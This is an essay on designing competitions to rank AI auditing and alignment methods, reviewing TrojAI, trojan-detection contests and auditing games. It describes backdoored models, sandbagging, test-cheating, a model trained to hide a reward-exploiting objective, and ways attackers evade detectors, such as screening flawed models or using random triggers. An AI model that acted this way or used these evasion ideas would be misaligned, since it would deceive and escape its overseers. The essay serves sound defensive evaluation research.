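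Even after a developer chooses a good method, someone still needs to watch for attacks. Vassilev observes that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in another system that shares it. A stolen AES key opens one user's messages, whereas a successful jailbreak may work for anyone who copies it until the developer blocks it. A developer who waited for the next round of a competition would leave users exposed for months.

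### Whether a break exists and what it costs to find

Suppose there is always some prompt that gets through. AES has a comparable weakness, since an attacker who tries every key is certain to find the right one. At a trillion keys a second, that would take about 10¹⁹ years even for the shortest permitted keys. People trust the cipher because nobody has found a practical attack.

Vassilev wants this kind of protection for AI. In the announcement, he says the goal is to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can spend. The theorem has no bearing on that cost, and he points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find an exploit. Goertzel, in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, makes much the same point about a reported US government demand that the AI company Anthropic make its Fable model impossible to jailbreak. He thinks nobody can eliminate every risk of abuse,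 just as nobody can make a house impossible to burgle, but a developer can reduce the risk and keep it down under attack. If the cost of finding exploits is what matters, an organiser could in principle rank methods by how much they raise it.

The comparison with AES breaks down because a large number of possibilities protects a cipher's user but makes a language model harder to defend. Someone attacking AES has to search for the key, whereas a model's defender would have to check every prompt and the attacker needs only one that works. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes that a real machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so a defender could in principle establish its safety by checking every state it can reach, but in practice there are far too many. An attacker would be stuck if working prompts were as rare as a correct AES key, but would soon succeed if one in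 a thousand worked. A theorem about whether a breaking prompt exists can't establish how rare such prompts are, and for now the only way to estimate how much work an attack takes is to have skilled people attack the system and record how long they need.

### Auditing methods and motives

Vassilev's definition of alignment covers only which prompts a system blocks, not what a model is trying to do, so his theorem gives little guidance about alignment techniques in the sense used here.

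It also leaves auditing methods mostly unaffected. An auditor has to say whether a particular model, which is a finite object, has a hidden flaw. There is an impossibility result here too, in work by Melo and colleagues that Amer and colleagues cite. It applies Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, to the question of whether a model is aligned. But *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes two questions that are often confused. Exhaustive search can settle whether any one fixed finite system is safe, though it may take an impractically long time, but no algorithm can settle the question for all finite systems at once. A competition would score auditing methods on perhaps a few dozen models with flaws planted by the red team,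 so a method wouldn't need to be right about every possible model.

Vassilev's practical observation does apply to alignment. An auditor who only talks to a model cannot try every prompt, so he cannot rule out a sleeper agent whose trigger he never types. This is a reason to accept entries that examine a model's internals or training data. Organisers should also ask designers which kinds of flaw their method detects and how often, and be suspicious of anyone who promises to catch them all.

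### What continuous testing leaves out

Vassilev's loop can improve each company's defences without anyone learning which company's method was better. Suppose one company's red team finds forty new jailbreaks in a month and another's finds ten. The second company may have better guardrails or worse testers. The two teams also attacked different systems under different policies, and by the following month both companies will have changed their guardrails, so the counts will be out of date.

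It is also unclear how anyone would know that the loop had succeeded. Vassilev hopes for an equilibrium in which attacks are too expensive to be worthwhile, but neither he nor NIST gives a way to measure what an attack costs or what attackers can afford. In a competition, designers have to commit to a figure for the cost of an attack, which attackers can then prove wrong.

Some of these problems can be fixed without a competition. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who established CAISI, calls for public, standardised tools for testing AI systems and for consistent checks against public safety benchmarks. Shared tests would give developers a common target and make their results comparable, but they would mostly compare finished systems rather than the techniques behind them.

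Shared tests would not force anyone to choose a method, either. People complained about DES for twenty years before NIST set a timetable for replacing it, and the timetable then obliged NIST to pick one of five finalists that nobody had broken. It also prevented Deutsche Telekom from staying in the competition indefinitely by patching MAGENTA, a weak design, after every attack. Under continuous testing, a developer can keep patching a weak method indefinitely because no break eliminates it.

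Still, a competition need not be a one-time test. Researchers broke SIKE after NIST had made its first post-quantum selection, while the agency was still studying the remaining candidates. Developers could likewise choose a method through a competition and keep testing the systems they build with it. Entries could even be procedures for updating guardrails. Attackers would report each jailbreak as they found it, every procedure would have the same amount of time to update the guardrails, and the organiser would record whether the next jailbreak took longer to find.

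## What the target and the submissions would have to specify

A competition would first need a call for proposals. Cryptographers can write one because a cipher's designers make claims that outsiders can refute. Alignment researchers would have to find claims that can be refuted in the same way, and some of what people most want to know about a model probably can't be included in a call.

### Claims that a stranger can refute

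A cipher's designers claim that no attack takes fewer than a stated number of steps, and everyone agrees on what would prove them wrong. Suppose a company enters a model and claims that it has no deceptive motives. Attackers would look for a counterexample to this claim too, but they would struggle to show that they had found one. An attacker might produce a transcript in which the model tells a user that it has run tests when it hasn't, and call this deception. The company could reply that the model made a mistake, copied the way people usually write up their work, or was playing a role that the attacker had set up. No agreed test would settle the argument, so the company could keep its claim whatever the attackers found.

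The same difficulty affects tools for detecting deception. To test such a tool, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack such examples. They also consider several workarounds, which they think are valuable but not enough on their own.

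An organiser could avoid part of the problem by asking only for claims about behaviour. For example, anyone with the model and the phrase can check the claim "This model writes insecure code whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase". The entrant could then make a claim about an auditing method instead of a model, such as that it detects 95 per cent of models with a hidden behaviour of this sort and wrongly flags at most 5 per cent of models without one. Attackers can refute that claim, but they need statistics to do so.

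### Planted flaws and natural ones

A red team knows which flaws it planted in a model, so the designers of an auditing method can't dispute a miss. Nobody has such a list for flaws that arise during ordinary training. Some of these show in the model's behaviour, and people can label transcripts in which it flatters users or tampers with the tests it is supposed to pass. But a hidden objective might have no visible effect until the model's circumstances change. The organiser can't tell whether a method that reports one has made a discovery or raised a false alarm, or whether a method that reports nothing has missed something.

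This uncertainty also affects the models without planted flaws, which the organiser needs for measuring false alarms. The red team added no flaws to these models, but a good method might find a real one and lose marks for it. Ordinary benchmarks have a similar problem. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that errors in the answer key of a customer-service benchmark made AI agents look overconfident when they had solved the task. On a subset of tasks with the known errors removed, the agents' scores for predicting their own failures improved in almost every case. The organiser could let entrants appeal against a false alarm by demonstrating the flaw, but this would help only with flaws that someone can demonstrate.

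Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. A red team usually adds the flaw in a short extra round of training on narrow material, which may leave traces in the network unrelated to the flaw. An entrant could do well by detecting the extra training. The organiser can prevent this by giving the clean models the same amount of extra training on harmless material. A harder problem is that a motive that developed over months of ordinary training may look quite different inside the network from one that a red team added at the end. A method could then score well on planted flaws and miss natural ones, or the reverse.

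As a partial check, the organizers could keep frozen copies of older models in which people found a natural flaw after release, and see whether the entries find it too. There are few such cases, and entrants will have read about them, so the results couldn't decide the ranking. They might still show that a method works only on planted flaws.

### What NIST considers suitable for an automated test

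In January 2026 CAISI published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a program can run and mark. (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) The guide is voluntary and is about evaluating models, not competitions, but its advice on when to use a benchmark is a reasonable test of what an organiser could put in a call for submissions.

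*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends automated benchmarks for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and describes them as less effective for evaluations that are subjective, keep changing or have a human in the loop. Finding planted flaws in frozen models meets all three conditions, but judging whether a model has deceptive motives fails at least the condition that the task be verifiable. Under the draft, evaluators should also record whether a benchmark measures what they care about directly or through a proxy. The organizers of an auditing competition would therefore have to state that they use planted flaws as a proxy for natural ones.

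The guide would be less help with the public attack phase, in which attackers keep changing the test. NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. NAAIMES (2026), an international network that works on AI evaluation, has published its own guidance on automated testing, but it does not cover adversarial red-team testing. The organiser would therefore have to write the rules for attackers without much official help.

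The draft also concentrates on model capabilities. The Princeton researchers quote it as adding that many of its practices apply to other properties, such as robustness, and that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The worst case matters a great deal for an auditing method, because someone who wants to hide a flaw will look for a kind the method misses.

### A working example at Stanford

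The most conventional part of the plan is having strangers submit code and scoring it on data they have never seen. AIMS, a research lab at Stanford University, is now doing this in a contest for programs that predict whether an AI system will answer a question correctly, without running the system on that question (AIMS, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*). The lab first opened the contest in April, with an August deadline (AIMS, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open*, 2026). The current round accepts code until 20 November (AIMS, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*), and selected teams will present their work at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Sydney.

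The organisers define an AI system as a specific combination of model, harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools), harness version and setting for how hard the model reasons. They would count the same model under two different harnesses as two systems. An alignment competition would need an equally specific definition, because a planted behaviour could appear under one harness and not another.

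They divided the benchmarks at random into a training pool and a private test pool before preparing the data, so the programs face questions from benchmarks that are entirely new to them. Each program starts with no results from the system on the benchmark in question, then receives 1, 3, 7, 15 and finally 31. At each stage the organisers compute a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25, and lower is better. They combine the six scores as

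0.1 B₀ + 0.2 B₁ + 0.2 B₃ + 0.2 B₇ + 0.2 B₁₅ + 0.1 B₃₁

where the subscript is the number of results that the program has seen. This rewards programs that predict well from very little evidence. The organisers then average over all pairs of system and benchmark, giving each pair the same weight however many answers it contains.

The programs run on the organisers' platform for up to eight hours, including set-up, and cannot search the web. During development, entrants get feedback on a fresh sample of the hidden data each time. Code numbers replace the names of systems and benchmarks in this feedback, and the rules forbid entrants to work out what they refer to. The final ranking uses the same sample for all teams. Every finalist also submits the code and a technical report, and the organisers rerun the method to check the reported results.

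Most of this would carry over to auditing methods with little change. The organisers have an easier job in one respect, because their answer key is a record of which questions each system got right. Also, nobody is building AI systems to make the predictions fail, so an entrant only needs a good average.

NIST (2026) has started a similar programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in which some participants supply private datasets, others supply models, and the agency tests the models without releasing the data. Red teams could supply flawed models to an auditing competition on the same terms. NIST is also launching a challenge that tests both methods for watermarking AI-generated images and methods for detecting the watermarks, so it has some experience of testing two opposing sides.

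### An illustrative call for an auditing method

The call below is an illustration. No organiser has issued it, and other figures might serve as well.

| Item | Illustrative terms |
|---|---|
| Question | Does this model have a planted behaviour of one of five listed types? The entry returns a score from 0 to 1. |
| Target | 600 frozen models, made from four open-weight models. Half have one planted behaviour each. The other half have had equally long extra training on harmless material. |
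| Access | Separate rankings for methods that use outputs only, outputs and internal activations, or both of these and the training data. |
| Compute | Two hours per model on one stated type of chip. |
| Submission | A full specification, code that runs without human help or internet access, and the scores it should give on ten practice models. |
| Claim | At least 95 per cent detection, with at most 5 per cent false alarms, at a threshold that the entrant fixes in advance. |
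| Attackers | They know the code and the threshold. They choose the behaviour, the training data and the training procedure, and may spend 1,000 chip-hours. They may not use the entry to screen finished models. |
| Break | A repeatable procedure for making flawed models that the entry misses more often than its designers claimed. |

The practice models correspond to the known-answer tests in a NIST submission package. The three levels of access reflect what different users have. An outside evaluator may see only a model's answers, while someone with the weights can also read its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce an answer. A developer also has the training data. If the organiser ranked methods from all three levels together, those that search the training data might well win, and an outside evaluator would not learn which method to use.

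The call also has to specify whether entrants may identify the public model that a suspect model came from and compare the two. The rules of the sandbagging game forbade this.

The compute limit is meant to stop an entrant from winning by spending more. CAISI's draft gives similar advice, and DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). At two hours per model, each entry in the illustrative contest would need 1,200 chip-hours, and forty entries would need 48,000.

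The claim has to include the false-alarm rate, because a method could detect every flaw by flagging every model. Even with a rate of 5 per cent, most warnings can be false when flaws are rare. If a developer checks 2,000 models and 20 have a flaw, a method that just meets the claim will catch 19 of them but also flag 99 of the 1,980 clean ones, so fewer than one in six of its warnings will be right.

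An organiser might prefer entries that describe the flaw, as the auditor does in Hubinger's game, because a developer can do more with a description than with a score. But someone has to judge whether each description is close enough to the actual flaw, and entrants will dispute the marks. A program can mark entries that give a score instead, though a score is cruder.

### How many models the organiser needs

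Suppose an entry misses a proportion *p* of flawed models, and the organiser tries it on *n* of them, each independent of the rest. The chance that it catches them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does catch them all, the organiser can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any miss rate for which that chance was below 5 per cent. The highest miss rate still in the running is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

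Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With no misses in 30 models, the miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. Claiming 95 per cent detection requires 59 models without a miss, and claiming 99 per cent requires 299.

Requiring a perfect score is harsh, though. An entry that misses only 0.5 per cent of flawed models, half what a 99 per cent claim allows, would miss at least one of 299 about 78 per cent of the time. If the organiser tolerates one miss, the test needs 473 flawed models to support the same claim. This is why the illustrative call sets the claim at 95 per cent and supplies 300 flawed models. An entry can then miss eight of them and still support its claim, and the same goes for false alarms on the 300 clean models. However, all eight misses could belong to one of the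 five types of behaviour. With 60 models per type, the miss rate for that type would be 13 per cent. If designers made a separate 95 per cent claim for each type, the entry could not miss any flawed models.

A large field of entrants also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. An entry that misses exactly 5 per cent of flawed models has about a 3.4 per cent chance of missing eight or fewer out of 300. If forty such entries competed and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 75 per cent. The organiser would therefore need to test the finalists on a second hidden set of models.

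### Why variants don't count as separate trials

All of this assumes that the 300 models are independent, but the easiest way to make that many is to vary a few. A red team could devise 30 behaviours and plant each one in ten models, changing the trigger phrase or the training data each time. A method that misses one model that has learned to write insecure code on a signal will probably miss the other nine. In the extreme case, a method catches either all ten variants of a behaviour or none, so the organiser has run only 30 independent trials, and a method with a perfect score could still have a miss rate of nearly 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

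Real cases will usually lie in between. The standard approximation in survey statistics divides the number of models by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants of each behaviour and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, 300 models are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 5.5 per cent.

Running an entry several times on the same model adds even less. The Princeton researchers ran each of their tasks five times because AI agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and an auditing method that uses an AI agent to investigate would also need repeated runs. But five runs on each of 300 models show how consistent the method is, and are not equivalent to testing it on 1,500 models.

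Ten models with the same behaviour but different triggers are good evidence for a narrower claim about how well the method finds that behaviour. NIST AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of AI evaluation, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. It recommends a type of statistical model that can estimate both, and illustrates it with 22 language models on three benchmarks. An auditing competition could use the same technique to estimate how much detection varies between behaviours and how much it varies between variants of one behaviour.

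The organiser should also hold back whole behaviours, as AIMS holds back whole benchmarks. If entrants can practise on nine variants of a behaviour and then face the tenth, a good score may only show that they learned to recognise the first nine. Even 300 unrelated behaviours are only a sample of what the red teams thought of, so the 3/*n* rule gives no protection against a type of flaw that none of them considered.

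### What counts as a break

The attack phase partly makes up for this, since it lets anyone add a new type of flaw within the rules. But if the designers claim 95 per cent detection, a single missed model can't count as a break, because the claim allows for some misses. An attacker who knows the code could make 400 flawed models by an ordinary method, run the entry on all of them and submit only the 20 or so that it missed. These would seem to discredit the entry, even though missing 20 out of 400 is consistent with the claim.

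The illustrative call therefore requires the attacker to submit a procedure for making flawed models. The organiser uses it to make 20 new ones, and the entry examines them. An entry that catches at least 95 per cent of models made this way will miss four or more out of 20 less than 2 per cent of the time, so four misses would be good evidence of a break. The 20 models can all be variants of one behaviour, because the claim being tested is that the entry will catch 95 per cent of the models from any procedure within the rules. This claim is much closer to a cipher designer's than a claim about average performance on the organiser's test set would be, and attackers need far fewer models to refute it than the organiser needs to support it.

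The rule against screening is more debatable. A real adversary with a copy of the detector could train ten flawed models and keep whichever one it rated least suspicious. If the detector missed each model independently 5 per cent of the time, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the ten got past it. The organiser could allow screening and count it towards the attacker's budget, but then few entrants would claim a 95 per cent detection rate. Under either rule, the call has to fix the number of attempts, because the detection rate means very little without it.

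Attackers would also have to prove that their models were flawed, since otherwise they could submit harmless ones and complain that the entry found nothing. The call might require a short program that produces the bad behaviour in at least 90 of 100 attempts, and tests showing that the model is otherwise about as capable as the original. This requirement would exclude flaws that appear very rarely, which are among the most worrying.

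The organiser faces a similar choice about whether to allow triggers that nobody could guess. If an attacker uses a random string of twenty characters, no method that relies only on a model's outputs has a realistic chance of finding it. Allowing these triggers would probably eliminate every entry in the outputs-only ranking, which would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone choose between the methods. If the organiser bans them, the winner's claim has to state that they were excluded.

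### A call for a training technique

A similar call for an alignment technique is possible, at least for techniques that remove a flaw which is already there. An illustrative version might have these terms:

- Entrants submit a recipe, meaning code, any training data of their own, and settings that leave the organiser no choices to make.
- The organiser applies each recipe to 60 models with unrelated planted behaviours, made from four open-weight models. The recipe may use 100 chip-hours on each.
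- A recipe fails on a model if the red team can still produce the behaviour in more than one attempt in a hundred.
- The treated model must score within two percentage points of the original on stated tests of ability. Otherwise a recipe could win by ruining the model.
- A break is a repeatable procedure for making flawed models on which the recipe fails more often than its designers claimed.

Testing a recipe takes more compute than testing an auditing method, because every trial of a recipe is a training run, while an auditing method only has to examine a model. Under these terms, 60 trials take 6,000 chip-hours per entry, five times what the auditing contest needs for 600 models, and they can support a claim of 95 per cent reliability only if the recipe never fails. A claim of 99 per cent would take 299 runs and nearly 30,000 chip-hours. Attackers need compute too, because someone who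 thinks a recipe will fail on a certain kind of model has to train that model and then run the recipe on it, whereas a cryptanalyst can study a cipher with a pencil.

A failure would also be harder to interpret. A recipe's result depends on the starting model, the data and settings such as how much the training changes the model at each step. If a recipe works on three of the four open-weight models and fails on the fourth, its designers will say that the settings were wrong for that model, and they may be right. The call could require each recipe to include an automatic method for choosing settings, and count the extra runs towards the limit. That would apply the same rule to every submission, but it would favour simple techniques over ones that work better when experts choose the settings.

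Developers also use several techniques in sequence, and a later stage of training could undo the effects of an earlier one. NIST faced a simpler version of this problem when some users wanted to combine post-quantum algorithms with existing ones, and it left such combinations out of its call for submissions. An organiser could also exclude combinations, but a developer would then have to retest the winning technique within its own training process.

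Techniques that prevent flaws are harder still, because there is no planted flaw to remove. The organiser could start from a training set-up that tends to produce a visible flaw. For example, it could train models on programming exercises with badly written tests, so that some models learn to cheat the tests instead of solving the problem. It could then compare how often models trained with and without the recipe cheat on new exercises. This would work for cheating because people can see it in the code.

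If the flaw were a hidden objective, the organiser would need an auditing method to count the flawed models, and that method's errors would affect the count. Suppose the method just meets the 95 per cent claim and has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If a recipe cut the true proportion of flawed models from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, the method would flag 23 per cent of models without the recipe and 14 per cent with it, a difference the organiser could detect with enough runs. But it would flag about 5 per cent of models if a recipe prevented every flaw, and 5.9 per cent if a recipe left a flaw in 1 per cent of them. To tell these two recipes apart, the organiser would need thousands of training runs and a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate.

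## What contests to find hidden behaviour in models have shown

Several organisations have run trials like the illustrative call for an auditing method. These trials used planted flaws, frozen models and an answer key. The largest is TrojAI, a US government programme that began in 2020 and held its last rounds in late 2024. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid for it, and NIST ran the tests.

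TrojAI was about trojans, which are behaviours planted in a model that stay hidden until a trigger appears. Nearly any kind of model can have a trojan. For example, an image classifier might read road signs correctly unless a sign has a certain sticker on it.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with trojans, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The models ranged from tiny networks for spotting malware to language models with nine billion parameters. Each round covered one task, such as classifying images or answering questions, and most rounds had three sets of models. NIST published the first set with the answers, so that teams could develop their detectors on it. It kept the other two secret, using the second for scoring and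 the third to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the second.

Each team submitted a program that examined a model and returned the probability that it contained a trojan. Teams could submit roughly every twelve hours, and NIST ran the programs on machines with no internet connection. NIST didn't send the test models to the teams because people might have solved some cases by hand, and the aim was to get detectors that worked without their designers. Official entries also had to include a way to retrain the detector on a new collection of models. An alignment competition should probably copy this rule, since most of the models people will want to audit don't exist yet.

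NIST made later rounds harder partly by giving participants fewer practice models. The first image round came with 1,000, while some later rounds came with only two, one clean and one trojaned.

NIST's first scoring rule, cross-entropy, let teams improve their scores without finding any more trojans. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always says 50 per cent scores 0.69. One that gives a clean model a 90 per cent chance of having a trojan scores 2.3 on that model, and one that is certain and wrong scores infinity. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and cutting off the extreme ones. NIST eventually made the AUC (area under the ROC curve) its main measure. This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than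 a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The AUC removes the incentive to adjust probabilities in this way, but a detector can have a high AUC without anyone knowing where to set the threshold for a warning. The illustrative call avoids this by making entrants fix a threshold in advance.

TrojAI was less open than a NIST cryptographic competition. IARPA contracted research teams, and outsiders could submit to the public leaderboard, but Reese and colleagues say they had hoped for more involvement from the research community. Teams submitted only detectors, and NIST and its partners planted the trojans, so a team that saw a weakness in a rival's detector could not plant a trojan to exploit it.

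### Scores over successive rounds

The most successful detectors generally used trigger inversion, which searches for an input that would set off a trojan and flags the model if it finds a suspiciously effective one. The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It takes much less compute but worked less well as models grew. The table gives the AUC that three teams achieved with trigger inversion in some of the rounds, based on figures from Reese and colleagues.

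| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of a text, March 2021 | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| Sentiment of a text, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Summarising, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
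| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The ranking was only partly stable. Purdue University's group finished first or close to it every time, over four years and several kinds of model. But Indiana University's group led narrowly in March 2021 and fell far behind a month later, on the same task with new models.

However, the teams reworked their detectors for each round. Reese and colleagues write that moving to a new domain took significant work, and that much of the effort in each round went into tuning. So the table mainly ranks research groups by how well they adapt their detectors. An organiser who wants to recommend a method needs to know how well a detector works on new models without further changes.

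### The same detectors on other rounds' models

NIST's staff tested this by running each detector from the three image rounds in the table on the models from the other two. The August 2020 detectors that did well on their own round did somewhat worse on December's models, and Purdue's did poorly on February's. In the December round, a team from Arm and the University of California, San Diego did slightly better than SRI, but SRI's detectors from that round did slightly better on the models from both other rounds. An organiser who chose between the two teams on December's results would have picked the one whose detectors did worse on other rounds' models, although neither team's did well on them.

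All these models classified images, and the rounds were only a few months apart. The detectors kept working despite changes in a model's architecture and training images. They were extremely sensitive to the kind of trigger and to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. An auditor who gets a model from someone else may not know the trigger or the training settings.

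By February 2021 the Purdue group had submitted detectors that did well on the February and August models and reasonably well on December's. Practice on a variety of rounds seems to have helped, which is a reason to run a competition over several years. Combining detectors from different teams also worked better on the test models than combining several from one team, although the gain was less reliable on the third set. If this is typical, an organiser should consider choosing several methods, as NIST did with its post-quantum algorithms.

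The secret test sets showed that some early entries had memorised the practice material, since they scored far better on the published models than on the secret ones. But in the round that NIST's staff examined, teams did no better on the second set than on the third, so they had apparently learned little about the answers from repeated submissions.

NIST warns on its leaderboard page that the results "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

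### Perfect scores on language models

In the April 2024 round, detectors from four teams perfectly separated the trojaned language models from the clean ones. Yet Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are an unsolved problem and make traditional detection methods obsolete.

One reason for the difference is that the test set had only twelve models. If half had trojans, a detector that guessed would separate them perfectly about one time in 924, so these detectors were certainly doing better than guessing. But a detector that catches six trojans out of six could still miss nearly 40 per cent of trojans in general, by the sample-size formula for the illustrative call.

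The trojans were also well suited to detection, because each made the model produce a fixed piece of text. The Purdue group's detector, BAIT, depends on this. A model trained to produce a certain sentence will tend to complete it when given the first word or two, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each possible first token in turn and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. It got a perfect score on a revised version of the round at the first attempt, with no further tuning. In the group's own tests on 125 language models, it had an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five older techniques the group had adapted. But a model with a hidden objective may not have a fixed text for BAIT to detect. For example, it could quietly slant its advice in different words every time.

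Even a small change to the trojans made some of the detectors less accurate. Every trigger in the round had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. The staff ran the four perfect detectors on twelve models that had failed this requirement. The results varied a lot, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In a similar test on an earlier question-answering round, though, less reliable triggers typically lowered a detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

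### Removing trojans

Late in the programme, NIST also held rounds for methods that remove a trojan, which is close to the illustrative call for a training technique. It scored each treated model by

fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × *M*₁/*M*₀

where *A* is how often the trigger works and *M* is the model's score on a test of ability, with 0 for before treatment and 1 for after. A method gets nothing for leaving the trojan as it was, and nothing for destroying the model. NIST treated the first factor as 1 for clean models.

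For language models, *M* was the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, with entries up to late December 2024, covers 21 test models. The top entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and after its treatment the triggers still worked about 66 per cent of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 40 per cent, but its models scored 25 per cent on the exam, the score expected from guessing, compared with 58 per cent for the top entry's models. None of these entries came close to the limit of one attempt in a hundred set in the illustrative call, so an organiser who set such a standard today might well have no winner.

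### The academic contests

Machine-learning conferences held shorter contests during the same years. *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, at NeurIPS in 2022, had five tracks over two rounds. One track was for designing trojans that are hard to detect, so, unlike TrojAI, the contest had entrants on both sides, some hiding trojans and others detecting them. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), the page for the detection track, entrants had three months to practise on one set of networks and less than three weeks for the final test, and prizes totalled $50,000.

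The 2023 contest used a language model with 1,000 trojans, made up of ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. According to CodaLab, entrants received all the texts and 200 of the trojans, and had to find the remaining triggers. The final ranking came from a second model that they had not practised on, and, according to CodaLab, the practice leaderboard did not count towards it. This is a better design than ranking entrants on a model they already know, though the organisers had planted the same sort of trojan in both. Entrants also knew that the model was trojaned and what the triggers would make it say, whereas an auditor usually knows neither. The contest was still useful for later research, because the Purdue group used target texts from it to test BAIT.

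In 2024 the SaTML conference, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, hosted two contests, which Reese and colleagues describe. One used language models that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret trigger. The other used an image classifier with sixteen trojans, four of them undisclosed. Entrants produced pictures of what they thought the triggers were, and 100 people tried to recognise each trigger from a list of eight options. From the second-placed entry's pictures, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish, but only 5 per cent recognised the texture of elephant skin, which is worse than guessing. Its designers had built it mainly to recover small patches such as the clownfish. A user worried about textures would not have seen this weakness in an overall ranking.

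### Auditing games with human teams

A trojan detector tests only for hidden behaviour that is set off by a trigger. In an alignment audit, the blue team often doesn't know what kind of flaw to look for, or whether a trigger is involved.

Researchers at Anthropic ran such a contest in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training, then trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench*. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it.

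This is a reason to rank methods separately by access, as the illustrative call does. It is much weaker evidence about which method to use. Each successful team could combine several techniques, and there was only one model, so nobody can tell how often the same techniques would find a different objective. Only one team had restricted access, and it might have failed for other reasons. The researchers also couldn't repeat the game with the same people, who now knew the answer.

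The blue team in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* did worse. It could not reliably identify which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Some methods succeeded later, but by then the blue team knew which models were which. With one blue team and so few models, the game could not have produced a ranking of methods. It is better evidence about the state of the field, since the blue team made a serious attempt and knew that some of the models might be sandbagging.

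### Ranking tools with an AI investigator

*AuditBench* avoids the shortage of human auditors by using an AI agent, which starts every audit afresh. The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can converse with the model it is auditing and usually has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judges whether any is right. The researchers repeated this sixteen times for every combination of model and tool.

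Researchers built 56 suspect models from the same 70-billion-parameter open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter their users, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations that display it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each version against confessing, in a weaker and a stronger form, which makes four models per behaviour.

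The average success rates give a clear ranking:

| Tool in addition to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given start to the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
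| Transcripts from Petri, an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The ranking depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. On models trained on documents, the best tool had a success rate of 87 per cent with the weaker training against confessing and 83 per cent with the stronger. But on models trained on conversations, with the stronger training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain conversation without a tool, and none beat it by more than about two percentage points. Tools that examine a model's internals raised the success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly wherever the training against confessing was stronger. A contest that used only document-trained models would therefore have picked a tool with a high success rate that was of almost no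 use to a developer whose model was trained differently.

The researchers also tuned their tools on twelve of the 56 models, all with the weaker training against confessing. Their overall figures seem to include these twelve, which may make the tools look slightly better than they are. This can't explain the whole result, since the best tool did nearly as well on document-trained models with the stronger training, none of which were used for tuning.

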